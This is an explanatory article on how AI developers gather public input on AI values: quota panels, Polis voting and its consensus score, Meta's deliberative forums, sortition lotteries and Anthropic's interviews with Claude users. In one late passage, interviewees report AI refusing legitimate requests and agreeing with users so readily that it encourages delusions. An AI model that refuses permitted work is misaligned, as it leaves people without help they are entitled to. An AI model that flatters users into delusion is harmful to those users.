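# Representative samples and open sign-up in public input on AI values

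## How the public is asked about AI values, and who may answer

Public input on AI values means asking ordinary people, as well as engineers and ethicists, how an AI system should behave. AI companies and governments have run such exercises since at least 2023. They have asked about matters on which engineers have no special authority, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument, how it should handle a request for sexual content, and which risks a developer should work on first.

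A company that wants the public to write rules for its chatbot can invite only a group of about 1,000 people whose ages, incomes and home regions match those of the country, or it can publish a link and hear from whoever follows it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried something close to both. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have 1,002 selected US adults write and vote on rules for a chatbot, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*. In December 2025 it offered an interview to everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

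### From an answer to a model's behaviour

An opinion affects a chatbot only once somebody turns it into something the developer uses. There are three main ways to do this, and the first best preserves the public's own words.

Public input can reach a model through a written set of principles, which developers call a constitution or a model specification and use to train a model or judge its behaviour. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares possible answers against such principles, and the developer uses the resulting choices for training. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written rules are easier for people outside a company to read and contribute to than older training methods. Participants had written general statements about what "the AI" should do, and turning these into a constitution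 took some manual work. Huang and colleagues kept the statements with the broadest support, merged near-duplicates and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two scored about the same on mathematics and language understanding, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Changing the constitution therefore produced a somewhat different model, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

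The second route is to ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt. The developer then trains the model to give replies like the ones they prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that this method leaves values implicit in many separate judgements, whereas a constitution states them. They also insist on separating the training technique from the question of who decides. For example, a handful of experts can supply the rankings, and a whole public can write a constitution.

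Developers can also use rankings to revise a written document. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 recruited people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the results to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system drafted amendments to address them. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some amendments, postponed others and set the rest aside. Several steps therefore separated participants' preferences from the final rules, and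 OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

A ranking also doesn't show the reasons behind it. The same participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal*. When the researchers used the criteria to score new answers, a rater preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want, but predict any one person's choice rather weakly.

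The third route is to ask the public for advice. For *AI Risk Prioritization*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans in June 2023 which risks from AI mattered most. OpenAI agreed beforehand to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings, but it did not have to change anything as a result.

### How Polis works

Several of these exercises collected opinions with Polis, an open-source web tool from 2012 that is best known for its use in Taiwan. The convener, the organisation that commissions the process and decides what to do with the result, writes a short description of the topic and a first batch of statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) illustrates the rest of the process with the toy question of whether cats or dogs make the better pet.

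A participant sees one statement at a time, such as "Dogs are more loyal", with buttons to agree, disagree or pass. After each vote, another statement appears. Participants can't reply to statements, which removes the usual cause of arguments. They can add a missing point as a new statement of up to 140 characters, and if it passes the convener's moderation, other participants vote on it too. They can stop at any time.

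Few people see everything in a busy conversation, so the software has to choose the next card. It draws at random, but with unequal odds. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give each statement this weight:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

N is the number of votes so far, and E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map. Statements with a higher E are more useful for telling people apart. The last factor falls from 9 for a statement without votes to 3 after ten votes, so new statements are more likely to be shown. Agreement increases a statement's weight, with no matching increase for disagreement. Gelauff calculates that, at equal E, a statement that all ten voters agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that all ten disagreed with. A software error disabled the weighting between March 2025 and July 2026,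 so every statement had the same chance of being shown.

The votes go into a table with one row per person and one column per statement, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many columns to a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. This produces a flat map that places people who vote alike close together. A clustering procedure divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated.

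If the groups differ in size, a plain count of votes lets the largest one carry its favourites over everybody else's objections. Group-aware consensus is a score that corrects for this. For each group g, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with statement s:

P(agree | g, s) = (agree votes in g + 1) / (all votes in g + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

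Suppose 48 people in the first group have voted on a statement and 44 agreed. The estimated agreement is (44 + 1)/(48 + 2), or 0.9. In the second group, 39 of 48 agreed, which gives (39 + 1)/(48 + 2), or 0.8. The statement's score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes sets the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

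If a group of 900 agrees at a rate of 0.95 and a group of 100 agrees at 0.2, overall support is 87.5%, but the score is only 0.19. This is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high even when everyone else supports it. Huang and colleagues chose what went into the public's constitution by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement that scored 0.72 would have just missed it.

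The score depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Three groups that each agree at 0.9 give a score of 0.73, and five give 0.59, so the same level of agreement scores lower when the software finds more groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find them. Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 finished conversations from the final votes. The number of groups matched what Polis had reported in only 70 conversations, and in most of the others the recalculation produced more groups. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different score, the agreement rate in the least favourable group, which does not fall merely because there are more groups. Its experiments also defined groups by traits such as age, religion and political party instead of by votes.

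### Who may enter, and who sets the questions

Polis works the same way whoever takes part, and the convener decides who may join. The 1,002 selected Americans used a modified version of it, and so did 33,547 participants in a 2018 consultation by Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany that was asking early supporters what it should stand for.

The target population is the group whose views the organiser wants to reflect, such as all US adults or all users of a product. The sampling frame is the list from which the organiser draws participants. The two seldom match. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of attitudes to AI in late 2025, the target population was US internet users aged 16 and over. The frame was the online panel of the survey company YouGov, which filled quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity in each state until it had 51,993 responses. An internet user in Ohio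 who had never joined the panel belonged to the target population but could not have taken part.

That survey used a closed sample, meaning that the organiser selects the participants and nobody can join by asking. Under open sign-up, anyone may join, though some processes require an account on a particular service. This requirement can exclude many people, but the process still counts as open because the organiser does not choose among the account holders.

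Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who do differ from those who don't. It is most obvious under open sign-up. Closed samples have some of it too, because survey panel members once volunteered for the panel, and people who receive an invitation can ignore it.

Whether a process uses a selected sample or open sign-up does not determine who may set the questions. A company can let anyone take part and still choose the questions itself, or it can select a few hundred people and let them write the questions. *Recursive Public* is the nearest AI example of a process open in both who answers and who sets the questions. Chatham House (a British policy institute), vTaiwan (a Taiwanese civic participation community) and the AI Objectives Institute (an AI research group) ran the pilot with a grant from OpenAI and used Polis to find out around a thousand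 people's priorities for governing AI. The organisers described the first round as an open deliberation and called on people around the world to join. mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) records that one of the questions was what should be at the top of the agenda as humanity develops AI.

| | Organiser fixes the questions | Participants can add statements for others to vote on |
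|---|---|---|
| **Closed sample** | OpenAI's collective alignment study: about 1,000 recruited people ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen | Collective Constitutional AI: 1,002 selected US adults voted on proposed rules and could write their own |
| **Open sign-up** | Anthropic's interviews: any Claude account holder could answer a set list of questions | Recursive Public: around a thousand people responded to an open call and used Polis |

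The columns overlap. Anthropic's automated interviewer adapted its follow-up questions to each reply, so people could raise their own concerns but could not put them to other interviewees. Participants in the OpenAI study could write their own criteria for a good answer, but Hitzig and colleagues note that nobody else saw them, so each criterion was rated only by its author. Even in the right-hand column, the convener writes the opening statements and moderates the new ones.

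How participants are recruited also doesn't determine whether they deliberate, which means learning about an issue and discussing it before giving a view. OpenAI's recruits judged answers individually, while Meta's Community Forums had selected people talk in small groups before answering a final poll. Voting can also come before discussion. *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, an account from the Taiwanese government innovation unit PDIS, reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used Polis in July 2023 to set the agenda for face-to-face workshops on AI in the following two months. vTaiwan also paired online voting with discussion in its work on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how participants voted on the most divisive statements and then heard people from different opinion groups explain their reasons. Some of the people in the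 room had never voted online.

An organiser choosing between a closed sample and open sign-up has five things to weigh. Accuracy is how closely the answers match the views of the target population. Scale and cost are how many people the process can reach and how much money and effort that takes. Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for outsiders, participants or the organiser to distort the result. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions, options and statements participants can consider. Legitimacy, the hardest of the five to measure, is whether people who never took part have good reason to accept the resulting rules.

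## Closed recruitment: opt-in panels, random invitation and lotteries

Organisers of closed samples usually call them representative, which can mean that participants were selected at random or only that their ages and incomes match the census. Participants who match the census can still be unusual in ways nobody measured, such as how much they care about AI.

### What "representative" can mean

A probability sample gives the strongest guarantee. Every member of the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the answer that the whole frame would have given. For a simple random draw of n people, of whom a share p agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is:

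margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people and p = 0.5, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. If some people were more likely to be selected than others, the statistician weights each answer by one divided by that person's chance of selection. Refusals weaken the guarantee, because nobody knows how likely each person was to refuse.

Sortition ranks next. The organiser invites people at random, then holds a lottery among those who accept, with quotas to balance the final group. Anyone on the original list could have received an invitation. The group matches the population on every trait that has a quota, but its makeup on other traits depends on who accepted.

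A quota panel is guaranteed to match the population only on the chosen traits. The survey company starts with people who have signed up to answer surveys and stops admitting members of a group, such as women over 60, when it has enough of them. Someone who never signed up has no chance of selection, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply.

A diverse pool, for which the organiser recruits people from many backgrounds without matching them to any population, offers the weakest guarantee of representativeness. Its members may well raise an objection that the developer had never thought of, but the organiser can't tell from the pool how many people outside it share that objection.

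A single survey can recruit respondents in several ways. For a survey on AI, Ipsos (2025) interviewed about 1,036 US adults through its KnowledgePanel. In other countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, it used online panels, partner companies and river sampling, which recruits people while they are visiting websites. Differences between countries in such a survey may partly result from the different recruitment methods.

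### A quota panel writes a constitution

For Collective Constitutional AI, the survey research company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 people who matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues could not also match on race because PureSpectrum's demographic tools did not cover it. The panel could therefore have contained too few Black or Hispanic Americans without anyone noticing. The researchers also decided not to compare demographic groups' votes, for privacy and ethical reasons.

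Huang and colleagues admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI. One screening question asked which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and another asked which subjects they had read news articles about in the last four months. People had to choose generative AI both times to take part. The researchers added this filter because pilots without it had attracted spam, even after they tried other ways of explaining the topic to participants. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, citing a March 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

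The Pew figure is only partly reassuring, because it is much easier to have heard of ChatGPT than to have both read about generative AI and talked about it at home within a few months. The filter shut out nearly all of the 42% who had not heard of ChatGPT, and probably many of the rest. The panel matched US adults in age and income, but it consisted of people who followed AI news. Huang and colleagues say they want to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the whole US public.

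These 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Moderation left 275 statements, so each received at most about 140 votes on average.

The participants agreed with each other to a surprising extent. Huang and colleagues measured disagreement over each statement with a simple index:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

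The index is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the votes split evenly. Its median was 0.25, so on a typical statement the shares voting each way were 75 percentage points apart. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI might therefore cut across partisan divides. That is possible, but the statements were mostly general, and people who agree that an AI should be fair may disagree about what fairness requires in a particular conversation. Huang and colleagues also mention this problem.

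About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models trained on these constitutions scored as follows:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
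| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo is a rating system from chess. Here, human raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A lead of 22 points means the higher-rated model should win about 53% of the time. This small advantage for Anthropic's constitution was only just statistically significant. Its direction is also somewhat uncertain, because Huang and colleagues label the row "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness in the text. They found no significant difference in helpfulness.

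The clearest gain for the public's model was its lower bias. The bias test uses questions that lack the information needed for an answer, to see whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the principle in the public's constitution about being accessible to people with disabilities.

More surprisingly, the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of Americans on a test of political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which wouldn't answer survey questions the way its users would.

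None of these tests shows whether the matching on age, gender, income and geography made a difference. Only one public panel wrote a constitution, so it is unknown how much the rules would have changed with participants who had never discussed AI, or with an unmatched sample.

### Who turned up to Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums use Deliberative Polling, a method that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs. Participants answer a survey, discuss proposals in small groups by video, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again. An automated moderator manages the queue of speakers, encourages people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is rude. Polling firms recruit the participants and the organisers pay them, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Meta also provides equipment, an internet connection and childcare to participants who need them.

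In the best-documented of these events on AI, held over a weekend in October 2023, participants discussed what principles should guide chatbots. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels in four countries and asked them all whether they were interested in a series of online discussions. A third said yes. The organisers invited most of them to the forum and assigned the rest to a control group, which answered both surveys but did not deliberate.

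| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Finished as controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

The organisers had hoped for about 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. But fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part, and those people had already volunteered once by joining YouGov's panel.

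Chang and colleagues corrected for some of this loss by weighting the sample with a technique called raking. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches a target for age and gender, then does the same for education, and repeats both steps until the sample fits all the targets at once. Answers from a group with half its proper share of the sample count roughly double. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to each country's population.

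That conclusion holds only if the participants resemble non-participants of the same age, gender and education, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Before the event, 59.5% of the US participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Five months earlier, the Pew Research Center had reported that most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. Fast adoption that year may explain part of the gap, but people who use chatbots are also more likely to give up a weekend to talk about them. Non-users in the forum were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. A forum with too many users would therefore tend to be too permissive, although the two groups' views moved closer together during the discussions.

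To find out whether volunteers think differently from other people, it is better to compare the 5,476 people who were interested in taking part with the 10,868 who weren't. The control group is less useful for this because its members had also expressed interest. They differ from the participants mainly in not having deliberated, so they are useful for measuring the effect of deliberation. The estimated effect is the change among participants minus the change among controls. If support for a proposal rose by 10 points among participants and by 3 among controls, the estimated effect is 7 points. Attrition makes this estimate less secure. About 74% of the controls completed the final survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the forum turned up, so the participants were a more committed group than the controls.

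After deliberating, more participants in all four countries thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by about 4 or 5 points in Brazil and Germany. Participants also became more aware of some risks. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Across the four countries, the least popular statement about AI was that people would feel less lonely with chatbots.

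### Later forums on AI agents

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, had 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a separate sample for each country. Another 1,033 people served as controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the sample as representative by gender, and the participants and controls as similar in demographics and attitudes to AI. It lists the discussion languages as English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, so Nigerians who spoke only Hausa or South Africans who spoke only Zulu, for example, could hardly have taken part.

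Participants wanted control over AI agents more than limits on them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, and agents that respond to emotional cues. They preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers to having memory on by default.

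Dropout can be severe in these events. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban describes a national forum whose organisers surveyed 1,068 people and placed 570 of them in treatment and control groups. Of these, 271 completed the final survey, about a quarter of those first surveyed.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in holding a forum with 503 people from India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the participants as nationally representative samples. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to suit their culture by asking users about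 it rather than guessing from their location or language.

There were on average about 386 participants per country in 2023, 177 in 2024 and 252 in the industry-wide forum. Even perfect random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about 5, 7 and 6 percentage points. Errors of that size could reverse a narrow lead for one proposal over another, but not a large majority for user control.

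Separate samples are still useful where countries disagree, because a pooled average would hide the disagreement. Meta's forum on wearable AI devices, the *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, took place in the same month with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that the US participants consistently favoured individual choice about how people use such devices in public and private, while the Indian participants leaned slightly towards government rules for public spaces.

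Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the same method for questions of law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes its October 2025 poll on proposals from Colorado's law on automated decisions, covering topics such as housing, healthcare and work. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. For a group of 52, the margin of error would be nearly 14 percentage points even with random selection. The lab's list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also includes a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information.

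### OpenAI's diverse pool

The roughly 1,000 people who ranked chatbot answers for OpenAI in 2025 were a closed sample because the company recruited them. They lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, Britain, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

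This group could not represent any population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so the pool did not match the world's population, and it did not match the adults of any one country either. OpenAI also did not set quotas to match its own users. The company describes the participants as diverse and acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias.

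The mix of countries can change a result considerably. Suppose 60% of Americans in the pool would allow a certain kind of sexual content, and 30% of everyone else would. If Americans make up a third of the pool, overall support is 40%. If they counted for 4%, it would be 31%. Weighting could correct the American share, but it couldn't make up for the absence of people who can't read English. The 80% agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec is therefore an average for these recruits. The exercise is better evidence of where objections arise, because a few people with clear reasons may be enough to show this.

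### Random invitation and the second draw

YouGov could invite only people who had joined its panels. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public spend several days studying an issue and recommending policy, start from a wider list. Some French assemblies recruit by dialling random telephone numbers, and German organisers use population registers held by municipalities. Organisers typically send thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool of hundreds or thousands (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*). The final panel has tens to hundreds of members.

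Quotas are necessary because some groups accept more often than others. Suppose an organiser writes to 10,000 people, 4,000 of them with a degree. If 4% of the graduates accept and 1% of the others do, the pool contains 160 graduates and 60 non-graduates. A panel of 100 in the same proportions would have 73 graduates. With quotas of 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates, every non-graduate in the pool gets a seat, and each graduate has a one-in-four chance. As a result, 1% of the people invited from each group get a seat. The quotas correct the proportion of graduates, but the 60 non-graduates who accepted may still be quite unlike the 5,940 who didn't.

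Real assemblies use many quotas at once. In an example from Assos and colleagues, a panel of 100 people in Wisconsin must include 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, as well as 30 to 36 people with a college degree. Each person counts towards a quota for politics, for education and for every other trait used, so the organiser can't fill one category after another. Even finding out whether any panel meets every quota can be very hard for a computer. When many panels do, the organiser also has to decide what chance each one should have of being chosen.

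Flanigan and colleagues proposed an answer in *Nature* in 2021, and organisers now use it widely through free software. The method holds a lottery over whole panels that all meet the quotas, with odds that make the volunteers' individual chances of selection as equal as possible. The version called leximin first makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on.

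A very small assembly shows how this works. Two people must be chosen from six volunteers, and the quotas require one woman and one man, one person with a degree and one without. Ana and Beth are women with degrees. Carl and Dan are men without. Eve is a woman without a degree and Frank is a man with one. Six people can form 15 pairs, but only five pairs meet the quotas:

| Valid panel | Every panel equally likely | Leximin, using all five panels | Leximin, using only three |
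|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ana and Dan | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Beth and Carl | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Beth and Dan | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Eve and Frank | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the five valid panels are equally likely, Ana has a 2/5 chance of being selected because she belongs to two of them, while Eve has a 1/5 chance because she belongs to only one. Leximin makes Eve and Frank's panel more likely, until all six volunteers have a 1/3 chance.

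Volunteers often can't all have an equal chance of selection. Suppose four people under 30 and three older people volunteer for a panel that must have one member under 30 and two older members. The four younger volunteers share one seat, so the lowest chance can't be higher than 1/4. A method that only maximized the lowest chance might give the older volunteers chances of 1, 3/4 and 1/4. Leximin also maximizes the next-lowest chance, and so on, so it gives each of them 2/3.

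The last two columns of the table show different lotteries, though both give everyone the same chance of selection. With only three panels in the draw, Ana can never serve with Dan, although the quotas allow it. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, criticise the existing software because it tends to spread the probability over few panels. This ties some volunteers' chances closely together, and technical details of the program determine which panels are in the draw.

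De Azevedo and Gölz propose making the draw as random as the rules permit. In the quotas-only version, every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely, as if the organiser kept drawing names at random until a draw met them. A second version keeps each volunteer's chance of selection under leximin and spreads the probability across panels as widely as it can, which in the example gives the column with all five panels. They tested their methods on 86 real selection problems, and the quotas-only version could handle 78. Their panels tended to contain more varied combinations of traits than those from the existing software. When they left out the quotas for one trait, such as age, their panels were also more likely than the existing software's to meet those quotas by chance. However, the quotas-only version treats individual volunteers less equally than leximin does, as Eve's chance of 1/5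 shows.

All these methods select from people who have already accepted, but some of those selected never attend. Months can pass between selection and the first meeting. Assos and colleagues studied 22 Canadian and three US assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. They suggest that people with little money find it harder to overcome an illness, a shift at work or a problem with childcare. A panel that met every quota at selection can therefore be unbalanced by its first meeting.

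Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and some pay an entire duplicate panel to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead use records of past assemblies to estimate each panellist's risk of dropping out. Their program simulates many sets of absences and chooses the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on data from real assemblies, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates to pay.

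## Open sign-up: processes anyone can join

Under open sign-up, the organiser doesn't choose the participants, so there is no selected group for quotas and alternates to correct. Who takes part depends on how people hear about the process, what they need in order to join, and how much time they have to give.

### Degrees of openness

Open sign-up processes have different entry rules. The most open require only an internet connection. One example is the Moral Machine, a website from researchers at the MIT Media Lab, where visitors judged what a driverless car should do when it could not avoid harming somebody. Other processes require an account or reach only people who receive a link.

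| Who may enter | Example | Who is shut out in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | The Moral Machine | People without internet access, and people who read none of the site's ten languages |
| Anyone with an account | Anthropic's interviews | People who don't use Claude, or who use it only through an employer |
| Anyone who receives a link | A Polis conversation that spreads by word of mouth | People outside the networks through which the link travels |

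Requiring an account seriously restricts who can take part when the account is for the product under discussion. A translator who has lost work to AI and refuses to use it may have strong views on how it should behave, but she won't have a Claude account. The requirement offers some protection against abuse, since anyone who wants to take part twice needs two accounts.

A shared link has no such barrier, but it tends to circulate among people who know each other. An opponent of the German movement Aufstehen, for example, was much less likely than a supporter to hear about its Polis consultation. The organiser also can't calculate a response rate, because it can't count the people who saw the link and ignored it.

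Some people are also left out because they don't have time to take part. A Polis participant can stop after a few votes, but Anthropic's interview took 10 to 15 minutes, and people had one week to do it.

### Anthropic's interviews

According to *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans could take part if they had signed up at least two weeks earlier. These rules were slightly narrower than Anthropic's description of its December 2025 invitation as going to everyone with a Claude.ai account. Eligible users might see a pop-up in Claude, or they could follow a link. Anthropic adds on its privacy pages that the interviewer was not available through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their software, or in Claude for Work, the version for businesses, so a nurse who used Claude only through her hospital's account could not take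 part.

Within the week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had completed interviews in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible by number of participants, but points out that earlier record holders, such as the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of genocide testimonies, went into far more depth.

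The interviewer was a version of Claude instructed to hold research conversations. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and helps to analyse the results. In *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that one participant posted online, Claude began by asking what the participant had last used a chatbot for. The participant answered that it was for a problem with a VPN that had broken the wifi on a desktop computer. Claude then asked what AI could do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

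Everyone got the same main questions. After the magic wand question, Claude asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards the person's vision, and then whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or the person's values. The follow-up questions depended on the answers. Many people began by talking about productivity, and Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it. Someone who wanted AI to handle email might then say they wanted more time with their family.

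The Next Web takes this to mean that a deeper wish lay behind the first answer. That may be right, but the follow-up question also encourages people to name one. Few people asked why they want to save time will say they just like an empty inbox. If the interview had stopped one question earlier, more people would probably have been counted as wanting better work and fewer as wanting free time.

At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews total roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours of conversation, far more than a small research team could read closely, so Anthropic had Claude sort the answers into categories. Claude assigned each person one main hope and any number of concerns.

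| Main hope (one per person) | Share | Concern (several possible) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing more valuable work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |
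| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

The table's figures for hopes and concerns are not comparable, because each person counts toward only one hope but can count toward several concerns. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none. A person who wanted both free time and a cure for a relative's disease could count toward only one of those hopes.

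The figures also depend on which part of the conversation Claude coded. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of answers to the question about concerns. When Claude searched whole interviews for people who said unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions, the share was 37%. Claude may also classify responses more accurately in some of the 70 languages than in others, which would matter most for comparisons between regions.

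Low figures from open-ended interviews need particular care because they count only the people who raised a subject unprompted. About 4% of interviewees mentioned environmental costs and 5% mentioned bias and discrimination, but many others might have said these worried them if Claude had asked. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which reanalyses the same interviews, 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic recommends checking these findings with structured surveys that ask about each topic directly.

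Two of the less common concerns bear most directly on how a chatbot should behave. Of the interviewees, 11.7% (roughly 9,400 people) thought AI was too restricted, for example because it refused legitimate requests, and 10.8% (roughly 8,700) thought it was too ready to agree with people and encourage their delusions. Both complaints are common enough for a developer to take seriously, but nobody asked the interviewees when a chatbot should refuse a request or disagree with a user, and they could not respond to each other. The interviews are therefore more useful for finding problems than for writing a rule.

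Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes first may have made people dwell on the positive. It measured overall sentiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found 67% of interviewees on the positive side. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence that had attributed this figure to people globally rather than only to interviewees.

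The Next Web adds that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. Some people may be reluctant to criticise Claude to Claude. Anthropic had raised a related problem after testing the tool earlier on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms, who knew that an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI. Of these, 65% said AI's main role in their work was helping them with tasks rather than doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks fitted that description. The two groups of users were different, so the gap doesn't prove that people misdescribed their habits, but it is a reason not to treat an interview as a record of behaviour.

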